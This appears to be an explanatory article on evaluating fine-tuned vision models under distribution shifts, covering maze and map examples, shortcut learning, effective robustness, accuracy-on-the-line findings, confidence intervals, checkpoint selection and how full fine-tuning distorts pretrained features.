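# Out-of-distribution generalisation evaluation for fine-tuned vision models

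## What does it mean to test a fine-tuned vision model outside its training distribution?

A vision model is a neural network that works with images. It may sort photographs into classes, answer questions about a picture, or generate a new picture or video. Developers rarely train one from scratch for a single job. Instead, they fine-tune a model that has already trained on a large, general collection of images by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the job. They usually test the result on examples kept back from that smaller set. A high score shows that the model can handle more images of the same kind. It doesn't show what the model learned from the examples, and therefore how well it will do on other kinds of images. To find out, out-of-distribution evaluation also tests the model on images that differ from the fine-tuning images in a way the evaluator can name, such as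 their size or drawing style.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining is the first, general stage of training. ImageNet, long used for this stage, holds about 1.3 million labelled images. CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, train on several hundred million pairs from the web. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) cites an example in which pretraining raises a standard image network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, from 94% to 98%.

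Fine-tuning is further training after pretraining. It usually takes one of three forms, depending on which of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) are allowed to change.

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's layers, while linear probing changes only the last one. Kumar and colleagues write a model as f(x) = v·g(x), where the feature extractor g turns an image x into a list of numbers, its features, and the head v combines those numbers into an answer. Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained g and adjusts g and v together by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections that reduce the error on the training examples. Linear probing keeps the pretrained g fixed and fits only v, so it can only reweight the features the pretrained network already computes.

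The remaining form, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, was developed for language models. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d × k, B is d × r and A is r × k, with r far smaller than d or k. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and an r of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. The method relies on the hypothesis that the weight change needed for a new task is simple enough to be represented by this product. It is not specific to text, and developers also use it on vision-language models and image generators.

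Developers choose the training signal as well as which weights may change. Most developers supply a correct answer for each image and train the model to reproduce it. Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, used reinforcement learning instead. Their vision-language model proposed a list of moves through a maze and received a reward that grew with the number of correct moves before the first mistake.

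### Distributions and shifts

A distribution here specifies how likely each pair of image and correct answer is to occur. Statisticians write it P(X, Y), where X is the image and Y is the answer. For computer-generated images, the distribution is the generating program and its settings. For photographs, nobody can write the distribution down, so the word refers to whatever process of collecting and labelling produced them.

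*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines test data as in-distribution when P(X, Y) is the same for training and testing, and as out-of-distribution when it is not. The difference between the two distributions is the shift. An in-distribution test therefore uses new examples from the same process that produced the training data. Accuracy can differ greatly even between collections that look alike to a person. Kumar and colleagues describe a network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 that scores 98% on unseen CIFAR-10 pictures and 82% on STL, another collection of object photographs.

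The joint distribution P(X, Y) can shift through a change in P(X), which describes which images occur, or in P(Y|X), which describes which answer goes with a given image. When only P(X) changes, the shift is called a covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model that is trained on daytime images and then run at night, when a car is still a car. When P(Y|X) changes, the same image calls for a different answer, and the shift is called a concept shift. Terminology varies, and Tamang and colleagues use the term semantic shift, in which they include new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier for dogs and cats.

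The meaning of a low score depends on the kind of shift. After a covariate shift, a wrong answer means the model failed to apply the rule to new images. But a concept shift changes the rule itself, so a wrong answer may only mean that the model is still applying the rule it learned. Evaluators who want to know what a model has learned therefore try to change the images while keeping the rule the same.

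*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows, however, that the usual measure of change in P(Y|X) is ill-defined when test images lie outside the range of the training images. If large mazes could never occur in the fine-tuning set, for example, that set contains no rule for large mazes to compare with the rule at test time. The claim that the rule is unchanged then rests on the evaluator's own statement of the task. Almost anyone would accept that statement for mazes, but people might not accept it for a medical label that depends on local custom.

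*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) treats answering correctly on unfamiliar inputs and detecting that they are unfamiliar as fundamentally different goals.

A test image is outside the distribution only relative to a particular dataset, and a fine-tuned model has been trained on at least two, one for pretraining and one for fine-tuning. A pencil sketch may be unlike anything in a fine-tuning set of photographs but common in the pretraining data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that sketches, paintings and other renditions make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, a web collection of about 200 million captioned images, or some 16 million images, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that web datasets also contain images damaged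 by blur and compression. Evaluators normally measure the shift from the fine-tuning set, because that is the set they control, so a good score may owe as much to pretraining as to fine-tuning.

### One model, four shifts

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an image-editing model to solve mazes. A program generates several thousand mazes and their correct paths. Each maze is a five-by-five grid with even black walls on a white background, a green start and a red goal. The model receives a picture of the maze and has to return it with the path drawn in. New mazes from the same program, with the same settings, make up the in-distribution test. Several groups have run similar experiments.

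In a size shift, the program changes the number of cells, drawing mazes of ten by ten or twenty by twenty, but keeps the drawing style, colours and rule fixed. Larger mazes tend to have longer paths and more wrong turnings. The evaluator must either keep the cell width, which enlarges the picture, or keep the picture size, which narrows the corridors. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Planning in Image Editing Models*, fine-tuned on mazes of three by three cells and tested on grids up to sixteen by sixteen. Shen and colleagues instead lengthened the route, training on paths of at most five steps and two turns, then testing on paths of six to ten steps with up to four turns. The difficulty grades in *Reasoning via Video* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combine larger grids with extra branches and obstacles, so a drop in performance from one grade to the next does not isolate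 the effect of size.

A style shift changes how a maze looks but keeps its layout. For example, the same five-by-five maze might be drawn with hedges for walls and gravel for corridors, or in wobbly pencil. The openings stay in place, so the correct path passes through the same cells and the evaluator can compare the two versions directly. Wan and colleagues render their mazes in more than a dozen visual themes. *Thinking in Frames* (2026) describes a much smaller change, replacing only the icon that travels through the maze. In another of their tests, Zhou and colleagues replace square cells with hexagons, which is more than a style shift because it changes the layout and the moves available at each cell.

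For a real-image shift, the evaluator prints the maze, lays it on a table and photographs it. The layout and rule again stay fixed, but the other changes are harder to list than in a redrawn maze, because photographing the page introduces many at once and the evaluator doesn't set the size of each one. The page sits at an angle, a shadow falls across one corner, the paper has a grain, the lens blurs the thin lines, and the table shows around the edges. The evaluator also has to adjust the answer key so that the correct path follows the corridors' positions in the photograph rather than in the original file.

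Street maps are another domain for the model. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, defines a domain as a source of data with its own distribution over inputs and answers, such as one hospital's tissue slides or one wildlife camera's photographs. In the strict form of the test, the training and test domains do not overlap. The benchmark includes datasets on which performance drops and leaves out others on which it did not, so it is not a neutral sample of shifts.

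A street map differs from a maze more than one hospital's images differ from another's, because only the abstract task stays the same. *MapTrace* (Panagopoulou, Purohit and colleagues, 2025) defines this task for maps, but the definition applies equally well to mazes. Each image has a mask M, with M(x, y) = 1 where a traveller can pass and 0 elsewhere, and a valid answer is a continuous path from start to end on which every point has M = 1. All the visual cues that show the model where M = 1 have changed. In the maze a dark line is a wall, while on many street maps a line is a road. The rule for reading individual marks has therefore reversed even though the task has not, so whether this is a covariate shift or a concept shift depends on which level the evaluator has in mind. Shen and colleagues ran a test of this kind, in which they trained a model only on synthetic mazes and then tested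 it on street maps and transit maps without further training.

### Target cue, artefact and shortcut

Evaluators use all four tests to find out what the model relies on. In the maze, they want it to rely on the visual evidence of the walls and the gaps between them, which is called the target cue.

Now suppose the program makes each unsolved picture by drawing the solved one and painting over the path, with paint that is darker than the white background by too little for a person to notice. Every picture then contains a faint trail from start to goal along the correct path. The trail is an artefact, a feature that comes from how someone made, stored or collected the images and can correlate with the correct label. A model that follows it has found a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data without using the target cue. The in-distribution test cannot expose the shortcut,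 because the same program leaves the same trail in the fresh mazes.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the shapes could be anywhere, because it had learned to use location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would each have fitted the training pictures equally well. The people who set the task intended the network to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures indicated this.

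Geirhos and colleagues also give less artificial examples. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others. In an older story, which the paper attributes to a personal communication, rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

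Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by their results, as rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. The painted-over trail shows why it is safer to define them by the information they use. Larger mazes from the same program still contain the trail, so the model could pass the size test without using the walls, and the evaluator would credit it with a general skill at finding paths. If another program redrew the mazes as hedges, without the trail, the model would fail, and the evaluator might blame the hedges rather than the missing trail.

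The distinction between a cue and an artefact is not always this clear. To make their training maps, Panagopoulou and colleagues find the walkable areas by grouping pixels of similar colour, so the correct routes in their data tend to follow patches of one colour. Colour is a fair guide on real maps too. A baseline that extracts paths from the colour patches without learning had a lower average path error on real maps than their best fine-tuned model (0.79 against 0.87), but it produced a usable path for only 73% of queries, against 98% for the model, so the two averages cover different queries. An evaluator who only needs routes may count a model that follows colour as reading the map, while one who wants the model to work out which areas connect will want a test in which colour is misleading.

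Not every unintended method is a shortcut. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested general-purpose models, without maze-specific fine-tuning, on a core set of 100 maze images, and GPT-5.5 solved 96% of them. The models typically copied the picture into a text grid and then searched it step by step, which is not what most people mean by visual planning. Yet the walls still determined the answer, so the models were using the target cue. The method's weakness was that it required long outputs. On ten very hard 20×20 mazes, GPT-5.5 at its medium reasoning setting ran into its output limit and solved four.

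## How should a score after a shift be compared with the in-distribution score?

Evaluators usually get the in-distribution score by setting aside a random part of the dataset before fine-tuning. Repeating the random split makes the score steadier, but the score still applies only to images from the same source. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 in five ways and retrained a standard network each time. Its accuracy on the held-out part stayed between 93.5% and 94.0%. The network scored 84.9% on 2,000 new images collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could.

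A random split can also overstate performance on the same source if near-copies of an image appear in both the training and test sets. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) compared each test image by eye with its closest training image. They found that about 3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 had duplicates, and 10% in CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. One network had an error rate of 26.1% on the whole CIFAR-100 test set and 2.9% on the images with duplicates in the training set. When they replaced the duplicates with new images, error rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 on CIFAR-10, and the ranking of the six networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues estimated a higher share of duplicates in CIFAR-10, 8%, but the effect is still small. If a network scores 93% overall and 100% on the duplicates, its accuracy x on the other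 images satisfies 0.93 = 0.92x + 0.08, so x is about 92.4%.

Generated images can have much more overlap between training and test sets. A three-by-three grid allows only 192 different mazes without loops, ignoring where the start and goal go, so several thousand random training mazes will include nearly every layout. A five-by-five grid allows more than 557 million. With small grids, the evaluator should assign each layout to either training or testing before generating the pictures.

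### Four ways to read the second score

Let a be a fine-tuned model's in-distribution accuracy and s its accuracy after the shift. The raw drop, a − s, is the simplest comparison, but it is easy to misread because a model that guesses on both tests has no drop.

The gain from fine-tuning is s − s₀, where s and s₀ are the accuracies of the fine-tuned and pretrained models on the same shifted test. The comparison is fair only if the pretrained model can already answer in the format the test requires. Otherwise, part of the gain comes from learning the format.

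Retention is the share of the above-chance score that survives the shift, (s − c)/(a − c), where s is the score after the shift, a is the in-distribution score and c is the accuracy of guessing. If the two tests have different chance levels, each score needs its own c. When the model must draw a path, as in the maze benchmark VR-Bench, guessing almost never works and c is close to zero. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) doesn't correct for chance, and calls a classifier robust if it is highly accurate and keeps at least 90% of its in-distribution accuracy. Leaving out the correction makes little difference on ImageNet, where guessing among a thousand classes rarely succeeds. But on a yes-or-no test, a model that fell from 90% to 50% would appear to keep 56% of its accuracy even though it was only guessing. The requirement of high accuracy matters because a weak model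 can retain a larger share of its accuracy than a strong one. In the same paper, a small CLIP-style model with 36% accuracy on ImageNet kept 72% of that on average across natural shifts, while SEER, a much larger model with 86%, kept 68% but was still right far more often.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced effective robustness to separate robustness from general accuracy. The evaluator runs a reference set of ordinary models on both tests and fits a curve β that predicts shifted accuracy from in-distribution accuracy. A model with in-distribution accuracy a and shifted accuracy s has effective robustness ρ = s − β(a), which is positive if the model lies above the curve.

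In an invented example, a test shows a maze with four exits and the model has to name the one that the path reaches, so c is 25%. A developer fine-tunes one pretrained model in two ways, producing models X and Y. The pretrained model scores 45% on the shifted test. Over the relevant range, the reference models follow β(a) = 1.2a − 30, in percentage points.

| Measure | Formula | Model X | Model Y |
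|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | a | 70% | 95% |
| Accuracy after the shift | s | 60% | 81% |
| Raw drop | a − s | 10 points | 14 points |
| Gain over the pretrained model | s − s₀ | 15 points | 36 points |
| Retention | (s − c)/(a − c) | 78% | 80% |
| Effective robustness | s − β(a) | +6 points | −3 points |

X does better on raw drop and effective robustness, and Y does better on gain and retention. Without the correction for chance, X would also have the higher retention, at 85.7% against 85.3%. Y is the better choice for a developer who needs correct answers. A researcher looking for training methods that improve generalisation has more reason to study X, because it does better after the shift than other models with similar in-distribution accuracy.

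Effective robustness can rise while accuracy on the shifted test falls. Taori and colleagues found this in networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors. On a test built from neighbouring video frames, these networks were on average 6.7 points above the curve, but for ResNet-50, a common architecture, the training had lowered accuracy on the shifted test by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore count a training method as useful only if it raises both effective robustness and accuracy on the shifted test.

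### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness depends on a regular relation between the two scores. Recht and colleagues found one when they collected new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. The best ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Across their ImageNet models, new accuracy was close to 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.69 times the original minus 72.7 points. Both slopes are greater than one, so a one-point improvement on the old test went with an improvement of more than one point on the new one. This is evidence against the suspicion that years of tuning had fitted models to the old test images, since such fitting would have made later models gain less on the new ones.

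Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and fitted the line to the 78 that had no special robustness training. In-distribution accuracy explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on the re-collected ImageNet test (r² = 1.00) and 95% of it on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. The main exceptions among accurate models had trained on far more data, and they were only about one or two points above the line on the re-collected test. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), by Miller, Taori and colleagues, used more than 3,000 trained models to extend the finding to satellite images, wildlife photographs and other data. r² was above 0.94 for most of the shifts they tried. Changing the architecture, the length of training or the amount of in-distribution data moved a model along the line.

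These lines are straightest on a probit scale, which converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Recht and colleagues give a simple model that would produce straight lines on this scale. Each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill k. The classifier is right with probability Φ(k − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Its average accuracy over the images is Φ((k − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). A second test set changes μ and σ but not k, so on the probit scale both accuracies are linear functions of k, and therefore of each other. They offer this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It suggests that a classifier falls on the line when the shift has made the images harder for it in the same way as for the others.

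The choice of reference models matters for fine-tuned models. For the satellite images, Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch. For the wildlife photographs, the two groups fell on different lines, so a developer who fitted β to models trained from scratch would mistake a benefit of pretraining for a benefit of fine-tuning. The problem is larger with CLIP. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes CLIP models as lying well above the ImageNet line, and *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that the pretraining data of such models may already contain the supposedly new domains. To measure what fine-tuning contributed, a developer should fit β to other fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model.

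### Where the line fails

One exception that Miller and colleagues reported is Camelyon17, where models must detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy in distribution scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend in the line on ImageNet-A, which contains only images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than chance, while among more accurate models each extra percentage point on ImageNet brought at least eight on ImageNet-A. A shifted test built from one model's mistakes is likely to show the same distortion.

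*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, by Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), is closer to the usual fine-tuning situation. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and compared accuracies on 172 pairs of datasets. On some pairs, accuracy after the shift rose in a line with in-distribution accuracy. On others, models with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy had very different accuracies after the shift, all the models did badly after the shift, or there was no pattern. The researchers never saw a falling line, and concluded that maximising in-distribution accuracy was still a good strategy.

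Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, did find falling lines. They took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. Among versions of the same network, those with higher accuracy in distribution tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital. The range of accuracies was narrow, but it widened with a training method that pushes models to rely on different features. When they plotted all ten networks on one graph, using only the versions trained for ten passes, the falling pattern was no longer visible and the points formed the vertical band that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Four of five further datasets also showed inverse relations to some extent.

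A misleading feature is enough to make models with higher in-distribution scores do worse after a shift. Suppose the faint trail left by the maze program leads to the goal in the training pictures but into dead ends in the shifted ones. The more a model relies on the trail, the better it does on the in-distribution test and the worse it does after the shift. Teney and colleagues prove the equivalent for linear regression, showing that if a feature's relation to the answer changes enough, adding the feature lowers the in-distribution error and raises the error after the shift.

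In-distribution and shifted accuracy can rise together across models on a whole test set, even when one falls as the other rises on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over the whole set, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images. In PACS, where the shifted images were sketches, the largest such subset was only 6% of the test set. Although a search for reversals tends to find some, they chose the subsets using one group of models and checked them on another. A subset of the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal.

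In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that models' in-distribution and shifted accuracies fall along a line on many benchmarks because the shifted sets don't change any spurious correlation in a way that hurts the model. If they are right, a model's place on such a line is poor evidence that it doesn't rely on spurious correlations.

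### A harder test or a failure to generalise

A twenty-by-twenty maze may be harder than a five-by-five one even for a model trained on it. To separate difficulty from a failure to generalise, the evaluator can fine-tune a reference model on shifted examples, starting from the same pretrained model and using the same number of images. If r is its accuracy on unseen shifted examples, the drop divides into two parts:

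a − s = (a − r) + (r − s)

If a is 95%, s is 70% and r is 90%, difficulty accounts for 5 points of the 25-point drop and failure to generalise for the other 20. However, the reference model can learn its own shortcuts from the shifted images, and r will then make the intended task look easier than it is.

The reference model also needs enough shifted training data. Recht and colleagues added about 1,000 of their new CIFAR-10 pictures to the 50,000 original training images and tested on the remaining new pictures. Accuracy went from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. They inferred that either the shift was small or the network couldn't learn it. The new pictures made up only 2% of the training data, so the experiment is a weak test of either possibility.

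Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet networks that had never trained on CIFAR-10, so nothing in their training should favour the original CIFAR-10 test set over a re-collected one. These networks still scored lower on the new pictures, but the gap was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Training on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to explain part of the drop, and the rest comes from the new pictures being harder for current networks.

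The way people select images can unintentionally make a test set harder. Recht and colleagues built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. The sets all had correct labels but differed in how many crowd workers had agreed that each image showed its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for one, 3.2 points lower for another, and 2.1 points higher for the set with the most agreement.

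A human score can show whether the answer is visible in the image. Recht and colleagues asked nine graduate students to label the CIFAR-10 pictures that models found hardest, 500 from the old test and 115 from the new. The students averaged about 77% on the old pictures and 78% on the new, so the new ones don't seem harder for people. But the sample was small, and one student's 83% on the new pictures had a 95% interval from 74.2% to 89.8%. For a fair comparison, people should see the images at the resolution the model receives, and the evaluator should report any time limit, since it could greatly affect human scores on a large maze.

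### Confidence intervals for small tests

Shifted test sets are often small because someone has to photograph or check each image. If a model gets k of n independent images right, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an interval for its true accuracy without assuming that n is large. The lower end of the 95% interval is the accuracy at which the probability of k or more correct answers is 2.5%, and the upper end is the accuracy at which the probability of k or fewer is 2.5%. For 90% accuracy on 2,000 images, Recht and colleagues give an interval from 88.6% to 91.3%. For 80 correct out of 100, the interval is 70.8% to 87.3%. A model that solves none of 50 large mazes could still have a true success rate of up to 7.1%.

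When two models take the same test, the evaluator should compare them image by image. Suppose that on 200 images, model X alone is right on 24, model Y alone is right on 10, and both are right on 140. X leads by 7 points. If the two scores are treated as coming from separate tests, the approximate interval for the lead is −1 to 15 points. But images that both models get right or both get wrong don't show which model is better, and an interval that accounts for the pairing runs from about 1.4 to 12.6 points.

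Retention is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, so the evaluator can use a bootstrap to estimate its uncertainty. The evaluator repeatedly draws images at random from each test set, with replacement, recalculates the ratio each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. For effective robustness, the evaluator should also resample the reference models, since the line fitted to them is an estimate too.

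All these intervals assume that the images are independent. Twenty photographs of one printed maze carry less information than one photograph each of twenty mazes, so a bootstrap should resample whole mazes. The intervals also describe only one trained model. The spread on Camelyon17 shows how far training runs can differ after a shift, so judging a fine-tuning method requires several runs.

### Choosing a checkpoint

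Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during fine-tuning and then choose one to report. If they choose the one with the best score on the shifted test, that score is no longer a fair estimate of its accuracy. Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 60% and are tested on 100 images. Chance alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and if their errors were independent, the best would score about 69% on average. The inflation is usually smaller in practice because real checkpoints resemble one another and are tested on the same images. Choosing this way also uses answers from the shifted data to pick the model, although the test was meant to measure how the model does without them.

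Recht and colleagues found little sign that years of reuse had caused overfitting to the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets. But those sets have 50,000 and 10,000 images, and a test set of a few hundred photographs is much easier to overfit through reuse.

Selecting models by in-distribution accuracy keeps the shifted test data out of selection, but it can discard the models that generalise best. For each training run on two of their datasets, Teney and colleagues compared the checkpoint that scored highest in-distribution with the one that scored highest after the shift, and found a clear trade-off between them. This matters especially for fine-tuning, because robustness often declines as training continues.

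It is better to choose checkpoints on a separate validation shift, with its own images, and to run the final shifted test once. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on other shifted datasets predicted accuracy on a new one better than any in-distribution measure did. The validation shift still has to resemble the final one in relevant ways. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared language models across pairs of shifted tests after removing the effect of in-distribution performance, and found strong positive correlations for some pairs and strong negative ones for others. Developers should fix their selection rule in advance and apply it to every method they compare. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), testing 14 training algorithms under the DomainBed benchmark's standard procedure showed that earlier reported gains had come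 largely from inconsistent evaluation.

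## Does fine-tuning weaken the robustness a model had before?

Fine-tuning can make a model better on one shifted test and worse on another. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned every layer of a large CLIP model on ImageNet. They could also score the pretrained model, because CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning. It compares each image with a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and chooses the closest caption, a method called zero-shot classification.

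| Test set | Images | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | In-distribution photographs | 76.6% | 86.2% | +9.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Re-collected photographs | 70.5% | 76.8% | +6.3 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches | 60.9% | 57.9% | −3.0 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes | 69.1% | 63.3% | −5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 89.0% | 79.8% | −9.2 |
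| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 77.7% | 65.4% | −12.3 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the re-collected photographs, which are the most like ImageNet, and lowered it on the other four shifted tests. Average accuracy over the five tests fell from 73.4% to 68.6%.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain losses of this kind with a two-layer linear model, f(x) = vᵀBx. The feature extractor is a matrix B, which turns an input x of d numbers into k features for the head v. They assume that an ideal pair, B* and v*, gives the correct answer for every input, and that the pretrained matrix B₀ is close to B*. The fine-tuning inputs cover only some directions in the d-dimensional input space, while the shifted inputs also extend in others.

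Full fine-tuning reduces the squared error (vᵀBx − y)² on each training example. The gradient of this error with respect to B is 2(vᵀBx − y)vxᵀ, and each training step subtracts a small multiple of it from B. If an input u is at right angles to every training input, then xᵀu = 0 and no step changes its pretrained features, Bu. The features of the training inputs do change, and the head v changes to fit them, but for u it still receives the pretrained features. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

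In a small invented example of the effect, each input has two numbers, the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has found the perfect feature, B₀ = (1, 1). x₂ is zero in every fine-tuning example. Linear probing keeps the feature and sets the head weight v to 1, which gives the right answer everywhere. Full fine-tuning starts with v at 0 and adjusts v and the first entry of B, b₁, together. With very small steps, b₁² and v² grow by equal amounts, so b₁² − v² stays at 1. Training stops when vb₁ = 1, with b₁ at about 1.27 and v at about 0.79. The second entry of B is still 1, so the model computes x₁ + 0.79x₂. It makes no errors on the fine-tuning data, but its answer is 21% too low when x₁ is zero.

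For the general case, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the shifted error L of full fine-tuning:

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ]

Here σ is large when the shifted inputs extend well in every direction, and θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features' directions and the directions missing from the training data. The vector w* is the correct rule, B*ᵀv*, and ε bounds the error in the pretrained features. The term φ² = |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²| measures how far the initial head v₀ is from the ideal one. The bound is useful when pretraining was good (small ε) and the head starts far from the ideal one (large φ), as a random head usually does. It holds throughout training, so stopping early does not help. As the pretrained features approach perfection, linear probing's error on shifted inputs becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning.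 In distribution, full fine-tuning does better whenever the features are imperfect, because it can correct them.

Experiments with deep networks mostly matched these predictions. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy in distribution and 59.3% across ten shifts, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. The gap was widest for networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, where linear probing scored 79.7% and full fine-tuning 55.5%. Full fine-tuning did better on the re-collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the shift is small, and on a shift between types of animal when the researchers used a pretrained model with poorer features. Even when they used accuracy on the shifted test data to decide when to stop training, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%.

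The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the loss of robustness. In the linear model, features outside the training directions don't move. In a real network fine-tuned on animal photographs, features moved by an average distance of 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The difference is in the predicted direction but small.

### Training the last layer first

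If a bad initial head causes the problem, a developer can first fit the head by linear probing and then fine-tune all the layers. In the invented example, linear probing has already brought the training error to zero, so full fine-tuning leaves B unchanged. Kumar and colleagues prove that this order avoids the error on shifted data when the pretrained features are perfect, but the result is limited because linear probing alone would be enough in that case.

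In their experiments, the two-step method averaged 85.7% accuracy in distribution and 68.9% out of distribution, better than either method alone. It also moved the features of the animal photographs about a twentieth as far as ordinary full fine-tuning did.

Later results don't all favour freezing the pretrained layers. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies on six training domains and found the lowest out-of-distribution accuracy with linear probing (61%) and the highest with full fine-tuning (73%). The other five differed little from one another. These results could still fit the theory if the shifts were mild or the pretrained features were poorly suited to the tasks, but evaluators can't assume that a frozen network is more robust.

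### Robustness over the course of fine-tuning

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tested models after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Their main models were pretrained on JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million images, and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Effective robustness, the out-of-distribution accuracy beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts, rose and then declined during fine-tuning. By the end it had disappeared on ImageNet-V2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from scratch showed no significant effective robustness at any stage.

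Unlike the losses in the CLIP table, this decline in effective robustness occurred while accuracy on the shifted images was still rising, but more slowly than the reference line predicted. The models lost an unusual pattern of predictions. About 4.8% of ImageNet test images were misclassified by every model in the reference set, and the best of the effectively robust models classified 10% of those correctly.

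Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness did not improve when they reduced a model's forgetting of its pretraining data, which had seemed a likely cause of the loss. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet while learning CIFAR-10, but kept 63% when they mixed ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data. None of the several other remedies they tried preserved effective robustness at high accuracy.

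More recent work has found losses in accuracy too. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) fine-tuned six CLIP-style models on ImageNet in four ways, and chose each checkpoint by how well the model named ImageNet classes. They also tested whether the models could match photographs of birds and butterflies with descriptions that left out the species name. This skill peaked before the chosen checkpoint in 65 of 72 cases, compared with only 11 of 24 for the equivalent skill on ImageNet's own classes. The median later loss on birds and butterflies was small, between 1.2 and 1.7 points depending on the method. Each case was a single training run, and measuring a loss from the highest point on a noisy curve exaggerates it.

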